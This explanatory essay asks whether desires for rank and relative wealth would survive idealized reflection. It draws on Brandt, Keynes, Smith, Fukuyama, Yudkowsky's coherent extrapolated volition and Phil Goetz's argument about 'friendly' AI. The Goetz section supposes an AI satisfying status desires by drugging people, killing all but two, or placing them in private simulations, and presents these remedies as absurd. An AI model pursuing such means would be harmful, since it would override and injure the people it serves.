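# Desires for status and relative wealth under idealized reflection

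## Rank, relative wealth and idealized reflection explained

Most people want to be well off, and many also want to be better off than others, for example by earning more than their colleagues, living in a better street or holding a higher post. A choice between two worlds shows the difference. In the first, a person earns 50 and everyone else earns 25. In the second, the person earns 100 and everyone else earns 200. Prices are the same in both, so the person is twice as rich in the second world but has the lowest income there. Anyone who hesitates between the two cares at least somewhat about relative standing. In surveys that posed versions of this choice, a sizeable share of people chose the first world.

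A rank desire is a desire to stand higher than others in status, wealth or esteem, whatever one's absolute level. One person can rise in rank only if someone else falls, so rank desires put people in conflict in a way that desires for food or health need not. This is a problem for theories of idealized reflection, which consider what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood their own motives, rather than what they happen to want now. Some of these theories rest on the hope that people's values would largely agree after such reflection. A desire to be ahead of everyone else seems to be an exception, if it survived this reflection.

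### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He never defined it precisely, and later writers have used it in several ways, which *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) distinguishes. Hirsch contrasted a material economy, where output keeps growing as productivity rises, with a positional economy of things that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that crowding spoils, such as Old Master paintings, land by the sea, leadership jobs and quiet suburbs. On Tyssedal's reconstruction, Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. A growing economy can produce more washing machines but hardly any more seafront. Access to positional goods therefore depends on relative income. If two houses come up for sale in a popular neighbourhood,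 they go to the two households able and willing to pay the most, so a household's chance of getting one depends on how its income compares with the incomes of the other bidders.

Later writers defined positional goods by their value rather than their supply. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends fairly heavily on how it compares with other goods of its kind, as with a suit or a house. In the definition now usual in philosophy, from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, a good is positional if its worth to its holder depends on how much of it they have compared with others. For example, a bachelor's degree helps a job applicant more when fewer rivals have one. Hirsch's observation about supply still matters, because people will compete for a beach even if they don't care how they compare with others.

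*Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) draws a further distinction between "position-sensitive" and "position-defined" goods. A degree is only position-sensitive, because having more schooling than one's rivals leads to a better job through the way employers happen to hire. A society could weaken that link, for instance by assigning some jobs by lottery. First place in a race is position-defined, because coming first means finishing ahead of everyone else, so giving every runner a gold medal would destroy what the runners were after.

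### Four concerns that go by the name of status

People could take the 50 over the 100 for different reasons. One person wants a seafront house and expects it to go to the highest bidder. This person has an instrumental desire for rank, meaning a desire for what rank brings, and would take the 100 if a lottery allotted the houses. One reason to be careful with the example is that the stipulation that money buys the same in both worlds cannot hold for goods like seafront houses.

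Another chooser likes being ahead, and would like it even if nobody else knew the figures and nothing further came of it. This chooser has a final desire for rank, which means wanting rank for its own sake.

A chooser who wants the neighbours' admiration has a different motive, the desire for esteem. If all incomes were secret, this person would have no reason to prefer the income of 50, and might seek admiration by playing the cello well instead.

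The last reason is fear of being looked down on. Cass quotes Adam Smith's observation that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a European day-labourer in Smith's time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The labourer buys the shirt to keep others from treating him as inferior, rather than to outdo anyone. Someone who takes the 50 for this reason would take the 100 in a society that treated its poorest member as an equal.

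These concerns differ in whether everyone can have what they want. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each want to be first among the three. Only one of them can be. Growth doesn't help, because doubling all three incomes leaves their order unchanged. If each wants to rank above both of the others, they have six wishes in three opposed pairs, such as Ann's wish to rank above Ben and Ben's wish to rank above Ann. At most one wish in each pair can be satisfied, and a tie satisfies neither. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1) such wishes, of which at most half can be satisfied together. Frank made the same point about the top places in any ranking, which are limited by "the laws of simple arithmetic" (quoted in Tyssedal). Strict rank desires are therefore not jointly satisfiable, meaning that no possible state of affairs satisfies them all.

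The conflict depends on each person wanting to stand strictly above the others. If Ann, Ben and Cara each want only that nobody stand above them, a three-way tie satisfies all three. The desire for equal respect has this form, and Cass relies on this in discussing civic status, the rank that people hold as citizens. Equal civic status is position-defined, because it consists in standing level with others, yet every citizen can have it at the same time. It also allows differences in esteem, since a famous musician need not belong to a higher class of citizen.

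The desire for esteem is harder to classify. Ben and Cara can admire Ann's cooking while Ann admires Ben's singing and Cara's wit, and nobody loses anything. But if Ann wants to be the most admired of the three, she wants rank, and she can have it only if Ben and Cara don't. Much of what people call a wish for recognition could be either kind of desire, and the people who have it may not know which.

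### How the desire may have begun

The usual explanation of the desire for status is evolutionary. If high status brought people's ancestors allies, resources and mates, a desire for it would have spread. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested the link by pooling 288 statistical results from 46 studies. These compared measures of men's status (physical formidability, hunting ability, wealth, political influence) with measures of reproductive success, such as number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall effect size was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Effect sizes this small are practically equal to correlation coefficients, so the link is reliable but modest, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation among men. The figure for males of other primate species was 0.80, but the comparison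 is rough because that figure covers only dominance rank and mating success. The effect was 0.18 among both foragers and farmers, which suggests that selection for status-seeking did not grow much stronger when people took up agriculture.

The link could arise in several ways. Good hunters attract food-sharing partners, allies and wives, and other group members give way to high-status men to avoid a damaging fight or to earn favours in return. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of long-running fieldwork in Amazonian Bolivia, reports that high-status Tsimane men get support from allies and deference from competitors, but no more provisions than their peers.

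The evidence is limited to men, and the Tsimane review describes competition for status among women as less overt but equally important. The evidence shows that status was associated with reproductive success, which is consistent with an evolved desire for status but does not prove one. Von Rueden and Jaeggi define status as relative access to contested resources, particularly the deference or admiration of the group. That definition covers both rank and esteem, so their result cannot show whether people evolved to want rank or esteem.

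A useful origin also does not make the desire instrumental for the person who has it. A man can enjoy high rank without thinking about having children. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that something similar can happen with money within a single life. People first want money only for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and their wish to possess it can keep growing while their wish to spend it fades. Mill thought much the same was true of power and fame. This kind of history does not make a desire a mistake. The taste for sweet things presumably began as a guide to calories, and few people lose it when they learn this.

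### Three models of idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is the imagined process of correcting a person's desires by giving the person full information, sound reasoning and self-knowledge. The person's extrapolated values are what they would want at the end of this process. Nobody can carry it out in full, and philosophers disagree about what it should include.

Full-information accounts define a person's good by what a perfectly informed version of that person would want. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, drawing in part on Richard Brandt's work on rational desire, starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of A's own makeup and surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, were A+ to step into A's actual circumstances. Railton doesn't simply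 use what A+ would want for A+, because A+ has no use for more information, while A may need it badly. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make matters worse, and so would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. The same test would apply to a craving for promotion, with A+ knowing exactly what good and harm the promotion would bring. Railton does not assume that everyone would end up with the same final interests, and allows in a footnote that some people may need rather unappetizing things to flourish. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, states a related view for a group, on which values are exactly those things that we would be inclined to value if conditions for valuing were ideal. Lewis lists "who are we?" among the questions that this leaves open. The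 answer matters for rank desires because the more people "we" includes, the more easily one lasting disagreement can keep something from counting as a value at all.

Reflective equilibrium is the method that John Rawls made standard in moral philosophy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with considered judgments, which are those they make when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose by the answer. They then look for general principles that fit and explain these judgments. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, until judgments and principles agree. In the narrow version, the starting judgments change little. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics,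 and holds even firm convictions only provisionally fixed. Because the method works on judgments and a desire for rank is not one, the person has to ask whether they can stand by the thought that being ahead of others is worth wanting. The condition about gain and loss is hard to meet here, because nearly everyone has something at stake in how much rank matters. The method also doesn't guarantee that two careful people will reach the same conclusion.

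Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should do. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such a system act on what humanity's extrapolated values agree on, and summed the idea up in a formula that he called poetic. Each clause has a definite job:

- "Knew more" corrects errors of fact. Fred asks for box A because he believes that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is for B.
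- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. Fred wants to kill Steve and believes that he wants it for the protection of others. In truth Fred hates Steve, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
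- "Had grown up farther together" brings in other people. The extrapolation should include the ways people change one another, and not model what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" calls for restraint about the unpredictable. Where humanity's future choices could go either way, the AI should keep the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" limits action to wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose, by a weighing that differs from a majority vote.
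- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude some of their own desires. Before working out what follows from one of Fred's desires, the procedure checks whether Fred wants it to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

LessWrong, a discussion site with reference pages on Yudkowsky's ideas, lists reflective equilibrium and Railton's ideal advisor among the closest academic forerunners of extrapolated volition. It also gives an example of how self-knowledge could change what someone wants. A campaigner wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart. If the campaigner saw a full record of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would reconsider. A person who wants a bigger house "for the space" could be similarly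 mistaken about their motive.

Yudkowsky also uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. A self without envy is a short distance from somebody who is already ashamed of envying a colleague. But somebody who has built a life around winning might barely recognize that self, and its authority to speak for them is less obvious.

CEV goes further than the full-information accounts that Railton and others gave of one person's good, because it requires convergence, meaning agreement among different people's extrapolated values. Whether a desire for rank survives idealized reflection in one person is therefore a separate question from whether many people's extrapolated values can still agree if it does. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara might each reflect without error and conclude that they want to be first, in which case they would want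 three different worlds.

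## The view that reflection dissolves the desire for rank

If Ann, Ben and Cara stopped caring about rank once they saw the matter clearly, they would no longer want three different worlds. There are two reasons to expect them to stop caring. First, the desire for rank may rest on mistakes, in which case accurate information would weaken it. Second, many people may already wish they cared less about rank, and would choose to lose the desire if they could. The first reason draws mostly on Richard Brandt, John Maynard Keynes and Adam Smith, and the second mostly on Yudkowsky, though none of them argued for the whole view.

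### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Information can correct a desire for a means. Someone hoping to take a train home no longer wants to catch it after learning that it doesn't stop in their town. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to test desires for things people want for their own sake. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though it is not a form of treatment. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

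Suppose Helen, a surgeon, wants to become head of her department, largely because the head outranks everyone else there. She first sets aside whatever else the post would bring, such as higher pay, to see whether she still wants it. If she does, she gathers the relevant facts, including what the head does all day, how colleagues treat the present head, and how she came to want the post. She then repeatedly pictures these facts in detail, for instance while drafting her application. If this would eventually make the wish fade, the wish was irrational.

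Brandt excludes from Helen's reflection the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. A mentor she reveres must not talk her out of applying, and nobody may call ambition vulgar. According to Sennett, Brandt excludes these influences because each could bring somebody else's values into the result.

Brandt based his account of how desires fade on the psychology of conditioning. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways of unlearning a desire. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasure a person had come to associate with a thing. In inhibition, the pleasure stops coming. In discrimination, which matters most to Brandt's argument, the person notices how the thing differs from similar things they have enjoyed. Helen may have loved coming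 top at school because it delighted her parents, and the pleasure may have spread to every later ranking. Running a department may lose some of its appeal if she keeps reminding herself that it is nothing like winning a school prize.

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt listed four common ways for a desire to go wrong, and Helen's could go wrong in any of them.

A desire can depend on a false belief. Piper's example is someone who wants to be a stockbroker because their parents wish them lifelong financial security, and who then discovers that the parents care more about their happiness. Similarly, Helen may believe that the head has a large say in patient care, when the head mostly deals with budgets and rotas. Learning this would remove one reason for wanting the post, which is the influence she thought it would bring. If she would also enjoy outranking her colleagues, that wish could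 survive.

People also pick up desires from advertising or their culture, without having experienced the thing itself. Brandt's example is a dislike of a low-prestige job that might be satisfying in practice. Helen may never have asked whether she would enjoy running a department, because everyone around her treats it as the natural next step. If she vividly compared a week as head with a week in the operating theatre, she might change her mind.

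Other desires arise when a person generalizes from an untypical case, just as someone bitten once by a dog might assume that all dogs bite. Helen may have trained under a head of department who was happy and widely admired. She could correct the impression that such heads are typical by thinking of the others she has known.

The remaining kind comes from severe deprivation early in life, and Brandt's examples of it are close to the desire for rank. Childhood powerlessness may produce a drive for power, poverty a drive for wealth, and neglect a drive for recognition. If adults ignored Helen as a child, she may now want more recognition than any job could give her. On reflection, she might see that she is no longer ignored and has friends who value her.

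This last kind is the most useful to someone who thinks that reflection dissolves the desire for rank, because it concerns the wish for standing itself and not only its benefits. But it covers only people with the relevant history. People from secure homes want to get ahead too, and if natural selection gave humans a taste for status, many would have it whatever their childhood was like.

### Keynes and Smith on the pursuit of wealth

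In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that within a century the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel regardless of others' situation, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He thought absolute needs could soon be met, and that people would then turn their energies to other things. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, so he did not expect growth alone to satisfy the desire for superiority.

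Keynes expected growth to change what people admire. He thought societies had praised the accumulation of wealth because it built up capital, and would have to keep doing so for at least another hundred years, since "foul is useful and fair is not". After that, people could be honest about the love of money as a possession, rather than for what it buys, and would recognize it as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

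This plausibly explains how a whole society could overrate the pursuit of wealth and why it might stop, but it explains the desire for rank less well. Keynes thought that many people would still pursue wealth blindly, but that everyone else would no longer have to applaud them. He also expected people to honour those who could teach others to live well, so someone who wants to be above others could compete for that honour instead.

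In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith describes a poor man's son who comes to see his ambition as mistaken. The young man admires the palaces, carriages and servants of the rich and supposes that they would make his life easy. He works for them all his life, giving up a tranquillity that was always within his reach. In old age, ill and bitter, he concludes that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility", no better at giving ease of body or peace of mind than a case of ingenious gadgets.

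Smith nevertheless thought the illusion useful to society, because it keeps people industrious. He also argued that the rich cannot eat much more than the poor, so they end up sharing most of what their land produces with the people who work for them. But Liberty Fund, a publisher of classic texts, quotes his remark that the tendency to admire the rich and neglect the poor corrupts moral feeling even as it maintains the distinction of ranks. The social benefits don't make the illusion true, and a well-informed young man might be glad that other people are ambitious and still decline to spend his own life that way.

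The old man may not be a better judge than the young one. Smith wrote that people take this gloomy view when they are ill or in low spirits, and that the same objects look attractive again once they recover. He did think the satisfactions of wealth trifling when considered by themselves, and the old man, unlike the young one, has tried them. But fatigue can distort judgment as much as enthusiasm can, and Brandt's requirement of a suitable time does not settle which mood to trust.

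A more serious difficulty is that the old man's discovery concerns comfort rather than rank. In a part he added to the last edition, Smith argued that bodily needs are easily supplied and that people pursue fortune mainly for the respect and rank that go with it. He called the desire to deserve and obtain these "perhaps, the strongest of all our desires". Someone who wants a palace in order to outrank the neighbours will still want it after learning that a cottage is just as comfortable.

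Smith's portrait of the prudent man gives the view more support. The prudent man would rather enjoy secure tranquillity than all the splendour of successful ambition. Yet Smith counts care for one's rank and reputation as part of prudence, and his prudent man is unwilling to risk either. So the prudent man wants less rank than the poor man's son does, but still wants some. Smith also distinguishes wanting respect from wanting to deserve it, but this distinction is more relevant to whether reflection would reform the desire for rank than to whether it would dissolve it.

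### Wishing to be free of the desire

A person can want to lose a desire without being mistaken about the facts. Someone who envies a colleague's promotion may know exactly what the promotion is worth and still wish not to feel envy. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The CEV clause "were more the people we wished we were" takes such desires into account, as the case of Fred, who wants to kill Steve, illustrates.

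In Yudkowsky's example, Fred already believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become one day a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth, but Fred's wish to be free of hatred does not depend on them. It would grow stronger over the years even after he stopped believing in them. That lasting wish is a reason to let a less hateful Fred judge the plan. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is "human", meaning what people are, from what is "humane", meaning what they, being human, wish they were, and he wants the extrapolation to include both.

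Helen's case could go the same way. She may believe that a rival's success doesn't harm her, and hope to be able to enjoy it one day. If she would still have that hope as she learned more, and if a less envious Helen would reject the wish to outrank her rival, then her extrapolated values would no longer include that wish.

The final step in this reasoning provides little support by itself. If Fred cared less about music, he might regret the money he had spent on concerts, but that wouldn't show that his love of music was a fault. Weakening almost any desire makes a person less inclined to approve of what it led them to do. The evidence against Fred's hatred is that he wants to be rid of it while he still has it. The argument therefore applies to people who are ashamed of their envy, but not to a champion who is proud of wanting to win. It is a question for psychology how many people would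 disown a status motive once they noticed it. A further difficulty is whether a person could lose the desire and still be the same person.

Yudkowsky also acknowledges that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can make the outcome harder to predict, because someone who is unsure what kind of person to be is unsure about everything that follows from it. Helen, for example, might admire both contentment and ambition. He warns people against applying this reasoning to each other in everyday life, since they are bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, and nobody is entitled to tell Helen that she doesn't really want the post.

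### The argument from origins

A quicker argument starts from how the desire for rank arose. People came to want rank because it brought allies, resources or affection, and many now want it for its own sake. They have therefore mistaken a means for an end, and would stop wanting rank if they understood this.

As Mill's example of money suggests, a desire's history alone does not show a mistake. Kelley argues in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics* that the cause of a logically consistent desire cannot by itself show that the desire is unjustified for a person. Kelley applies this principle to a family of theories on which value depends on how informed people would respond, and says that Brandt's and Railton's theories largely belong to this family. On such theories, the origin of a desire matters only if knowing about it would change what the person wants. The argument needs a further premise,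 and there are three obvious candidates.

One possibility is that Helen's desire still depends on a false belief. She may vaguely believe that people will abandon her unless she stays ahead. If she would stop wanting to be head once she saw that this was untrue, the argument succeeds. But then she never wanted rank purely for its own sake, and the error lies in her present belief rather than in the history of her desire.

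Reflection might also dissolve the desire for rank by showing that it has lost its function. A craving that once protected people from starvation, for example, may harm them where food is plentiful. But a person who concludes that they should give up a desire because it no longer does what it once did is assuming that a desire is worth having only while it serves its original purpose. Few people would accept that about curiosity or the love of music. It is also doubtful that the desire for rank has lost its function, since high rank still brings money and influence. Keynes's forecast also concerns a function, the usefulness of avarice to a growing economy. If avarice stopped being useful in this way, other people would have a reason to stop praising the avaricious, but this would not show the avaricious that they want the wrong thing.

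The last candidate is that the person rejects the desire because of her other values. On learning that she wants the post because of an old rivalry with her sister, Helen might decide that she doesn't want to base her career on the rivalry. Reflection can dissolve the desire in this way, but whether it does depends on Helen's values. Her colleague might learn the same about himself and only be amused. Hubin (1991) does not count a desire as intrinsically irrational if it is irrational only because of other beliefs or desires that the person happens to have, since someone without them could have the same desire and make no mistake.

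### Correction or reconditioning

Critics of Brandt doubt that his procedure exposes mistakes. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. Suppose a baby comes to associate condensed milk with being cared for, and as an adult craves it to the exclusion of friendship. Brandt's procedure may well cure the craving, but Piper thinks this would show only that the craving was unhealthy, and that a theory of rational desire has to show more.

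Sennett similarly argues that repetition, vividness and good timing are not evidence. A person with good grounds for believing that a bridge is unsafe can rationally believe it without picturing its collapse fifty times. Drugs and behavioural conditioning can also change desires, but nobody takes this to show that the desires were mistaken. If Helen pictured tedious budget meetings every evening for a year, she might lose interest in the post much as she would if she received a mild electric shock whenever she thought of it.

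Brandt can partly answer this by pointing to the influences he excludes. His rules forbid electric shocks, because they are a punishment, and require everything Helen pictures to be true. Vividness also has a purpose, because people can know a fact without being affected by it, as many smokers do. Piper accepts that something like this is needed, and suggests that Brandt should have explained how information must connect with emotion and memory to change behaviour. Brandt's answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how much repetition counts as taking in a fact and how much simply wears down a desire.

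The procedure may also condemn too much. Brandt noticed that a person could weaken almost any learned desire, such as a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, by dwelling on the differences between its object and whatever first gave them pleasure. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only so far as repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper replies that what "would actually" happen under imagined conditions is no less hypothetical than what could conceivably happen. This seems too strong. A person can imagine both sugar and glass dissolving in water, but only sugar would, and people know that it would because they have seen it dissolve. To know that the desire for rank would fade, somebody would have to put many ambitious people through the procedure. Brandt's definitions cannot establish that prediction.

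In other cases the procedure classes too few desires as irrational. Brandt accepted that some desires, firmly learned at an early age, may resist any amount of information, and that his definition makes them rational. Sennett objects that this would include the desire of an alcoholic who fully understands the harm drinking has done and cannot stop. He reports a suggestion by the philosopher Norman Daniels to use stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken, but someone would then have to decide beforehand which desires those are. Sennett himself proposes a third category, non-rational, for desires the procedure does not affect. Desires it weakened would be irrational, and desires it created or strengthened would be rational. This is an improvement when it comes to rank, because if Helen's wish to be first survived only because it was too deep-rooted to change, its survival would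 not count in its favour.

### When information strengthens the desire

More information could also make Helen want the post more. Piper doubts that a rich person who reflects on a poor childhood will care less about wealth. The memory may give the person a reason for self-congratulation and strengthen the desire, or the desire may be too deeply embedded in the person's character to remove. Brandt's procedure covers all the relevant facts, including the welcome ones, so Helen would have to picture the budget meetings, the colleagues who fall silent when she speaks, and the rival who now needs her signature.

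Brandt could accept this result, since he never promised that ambition would fail his test. A defender of the view that reflection dissolves the desire needs a better reply, and can appeal to discrimination. The rich person looking back enjoys having escaped from poverty, which doesn't require being ahead of the neighbours. Similarly, Helen might find that she likes it when colleagues listen to her, which they could do without her outranking them. Where the pleasure comes from something other than rank, accurate reflection should separate the two.

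Reflection won't always dissolve the desire for rank. Some people may find, after drawing every such distinction, that they enjoy being above someone else. Vividly understanding how their success hurts the person below might still move them, but that depends on how much they care about that person. If Helen felt no sympathy for her rival, she could picture the rival's disappointment in perfect detail and want the post as much as before.

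## The view that the desire for rank survives and blocks agreement

If some people would still want to be above others after flawless reflection, more information won't bring their extrapolated values into agreement. Phil Goetz, who writes about AI and human values, argued in 2010 that this would defeat any attempt to give everyone what they value. He was criticizing the hope of building a "friendly" AI, a very powerful system that reliably serves human values.

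### Goetz's two kinds of value

Goetz started from the memoirs of the Hollywood actor George Hamilton and producer Robert Evans. He reasoned that rich and famous people can do nearly anything they like, so their choices show what people want when nothing holds them back. He thought he saw two patterns. Some of the people in these books loved things for their own sake, like a collector who is happy alone with his antique cars. Others wanted to have more than other people, and cared only that their yacht was the longest. A collector of Fabergé eggs with this second motive needs to show them to someone else, ideally someone with a slightly worse collection.

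Goetz first called the two attitudes "male" and "female" values, because in these memoirs the men more often used status to get something else and the women more often wanted it for itself. Readers objected that the generalization was doubtful and the labels distracting. He agreed that he had done no study and renamed the values "non-positional" and "positional"; his argument does not depend on sex.

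A non-positional value concerns a thing's own properties, and a positional value concerns its rank among things of the same kind. Suppose the longest yacht in a harbour measures 40 metres, and then a 50-metre yacht arrives. The first yacht's owner loses nothing if they wanted a 40-metre yacht, but no longer has what they wanted if they wanted the longest one. Goetz also called non-positional values mutually satisfiable and positional values non-mutually-satisfiable. The two pairs of terms don't match perfectly, since two people can want the same seafront plot purely for its view. However, a larger supply of seafront would end that conflict, while a larger supply of yachts wouldn't end a conflict between owners who each want the longest one.

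He then imagined two friendly AIs, each serving one kind of value. The first has a hard job, because it must work out what everyone wants and produce it. The second cannot succeed, because it must make each person better regarded than the others and can raise one person only by lowering another.

Goetz considered some odd remedies. The AI might send people on journeys at close to the speed of light, timed so that their periods of high status seem longer to them than their periods of low status. It might give them drugs that heighten the pleasure of high status and dull the pain of low status. If the goal were the highest average satisfaction, and people cared only about outranking others of their own sex, the best plan might be to painlessly kill everyone except one man and one woman. He didn't recommend any of this. The remedies are absurd because they leave the conflict in place and change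 only how long people notice it, how much it hurts, or how many people it affects.

Goetz argued that an AI serving positional values would take society in a completely different direction from one serving non-positional values. Yet both kinds of values occur among people living at the same time and working in the same profession. He inferred that human values already differ about as much as values can, at least in the respect that matters most here, and that reconciling them would be hardly any easier than reconciling all possible values.

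The evidence for this is thin. People who seek fame are probably keener on status than most, and fame may change what a person wants. One reader suggested that celebrities value seclusion because crowds pursue them. Goetz anticipated this kind of objection and argued that ordinary people are a worse guide, because need and convention keep them from pursuing their real desires or even admitting to them. That is possible, but it assumes that unconstrained behaviour reveals desires that everyone has, which is the point in dispute. The impossibility doesn't depend on the memoirs, however, because it arises whenever two people each want to be above the other.

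### Ways out that Goetz rejected

Some people who could exchange their status for other things keep collecting more of it, and Goetz saw no reason to assume that they were mistaken. The obvious response is that people who want status really want something that status brings, but he thought this simply denied that status was a value.

Another response is that an AI could correct the desire for rank. Goetz admitted that status-seekers might have mistaken a means for an end and that education might cure them. But the people who hoped for friendly AI also insisted that the system must never alter its own ultimate goals, because its purpose was to preserve human ones. Goetz thought it would be pointless to protect these goals in the machine while rewriting them in people. Anyone who allowed the rewriting would have to explain how to tell a real ultimate goal from a false one. Defenders of CEV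 reply that the person's own reflection decides. This answers Goetz for people who would disown the desire on reflection, but not for those who would keep it.

A third possibility is to give everyone the feeling of high status. The AI could study what happens in people when others defer to them, then produce the same sensations in everybody. Goetz objected that if consciousness arises from computation, anything that removes the competitive structure of the desire also changes the experience and the value. The only alternative is to put each person in a private simulation where they seem to have won.

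A simpler objection, which doesn't need a theory of consciousness, is that someone who wants to be the best pianist in the country doesn't get this by feeling like the best. If the feeling is false, a person who knew more would know that. Many people may want only the feeling, and they could accept the offer, but their desire was never strictly for rank.

### What remains once material wants are met

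A related argument is that conflict over rank will become more prominent as people grow richer. Economic growth can give everyone food, comfort and medicine, but not first place, so as the other desires are met, a growing share of people's unmet desires will be for status. Keynes had already suspected that relative needs were insatiable.

A numerical example shows that the argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose Ann has ten unmet wishes, eight for material things and two for rank. After decades of growth she has all eight material things. Rank's share of her unmet wishes has risen from 20% to 100%, but she has the same two wishes for rank as before, so the conflict has not increased. It grows only if Ann now cares more about rank than she did, or puts the time and money she has saved into competing for it. This may well happen, but it is a separate prediction. Some of the wishes that remain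 after growth will also have nothing to do with rank. For example, a person with every comfort may still want the neighbours to share their religion.

How much conflict remains depends on how many people want rank for its own sake. One participant in a later online debate claimed to want status only as a means to other things, and guessed that at least 90% of people want it for itself. That guess is weak evidence, and others were unconvinced. People often give up money for status, but they also give up status for money, so such trades don't show which of the two, if either, people want for its own sake. Much of what looks like status-seeking may be a wish for respect, admiration or love. Some also noted that in a group that prizes truth-seeking, claiming not to care about status is a good way to gain it.

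*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* gives a better reason to expect the desire for rank to survive after people correct their mistakes. The signs of high status differ enormously between cultures, yet people reliably learn to recognize them and then plan their lives around them. If so, natural selection attached people to a fairly abstract idea of status rather than to any particular prize. Correcting a mistake about one prize could then redirect the desire to another. A person who learns that a palace brings no comfort may start competing over gardens, or over who lives most simply.

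### Fukuyama's megalothymia

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama described a political form of the same problem in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He used Plato's term *thymos* for the part of the soul that feels pride and anger and wants others to recognize its worth. He divided this desire for recognition into isothymia, the desire to be recognized as other people's equal, and megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as their superior. His examples of megalothymia include both a tyrant who conquers a neighbouring people so that they will acknowledge his authority and a concert pianist who wants to be known as the foremost interpreter of Beethoven.

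Liberal democracy can satisfy isothymia by granting every citizen the same rights, but it cannot satisfy everyone's megalothymia, just as Ann, Ben and Cara cannot all be first. Fukuyama thought that democracies survive partly by giving ambitious people harmless outlets, such as business and sport. But he doubted that peace and prosperity would content everyone. He thought that people with no just cause left to fight for might fight against the one that had already won, because they were bored with a life in which nobody could prove themselves better than anyone else.

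This goes further than Goetz, who showed that some wishes must go unmet. Fukuyama feared that the people with those wishes would wreck an arrangement that met everyone's other wishes. His fear concerns actual people, though, and a megalothymic person who reflected well might see the harm in wrecking a good society and refrain. The tyrant's desire also requires other people to live badly, whereas the pianist's rivals can still lead decent lives. Reflection might therefore leave both wanting to be superior but persuade the tyrant to seek superiority in some other way.

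### Status inside the process of reflection

The desire for rank may influence how people reflect, as well as being something they reflect on. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years on philosophy and AI safety, gives his own experience as an example. He has spent most of his adult life in a community that admires careful, sceptical inquiry, and he observes that its members gain status by pointing out where others fall short of that standard. He counts his own repeated complaints that philosophers are overconfident among these criticisms.

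Dai has made the general claim since at least 2021, when he wrote that morality seems to work partly as a tool for cooperation, partly as a weapon against rivals, and partly as a game in which ordinary people gain status by displaying virtue and philosophers by displaying sophistication. *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends helping people to reflect on their values and organizing public debate so that better arguments win over time. In a more recent reply to it, Dai wrote that morality is in large part a status game, and that people rarely say so because talking about status tends to lower one's own. He suspected that this obstacle might be impossible to remove. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organization, interviewed him on topics including how status games distort morally important decisions.

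If Dai is right, even a unanimous verdict against rank would be hard to interpret. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara discuss whether being first is worth wanting. Ann says she has outgrown such things, and Ben and Cara admire her for it and then say the same. They now agree, but they may have got there by competing to seem the wisest, and the agreement might not last if the admiration stopped. Brandt's procedure guards against this by excluding the influence of anyone's prestige. CEV is more vulnerable to this problem because its clause about having "grown up farther together" is meant to let people influence one another.

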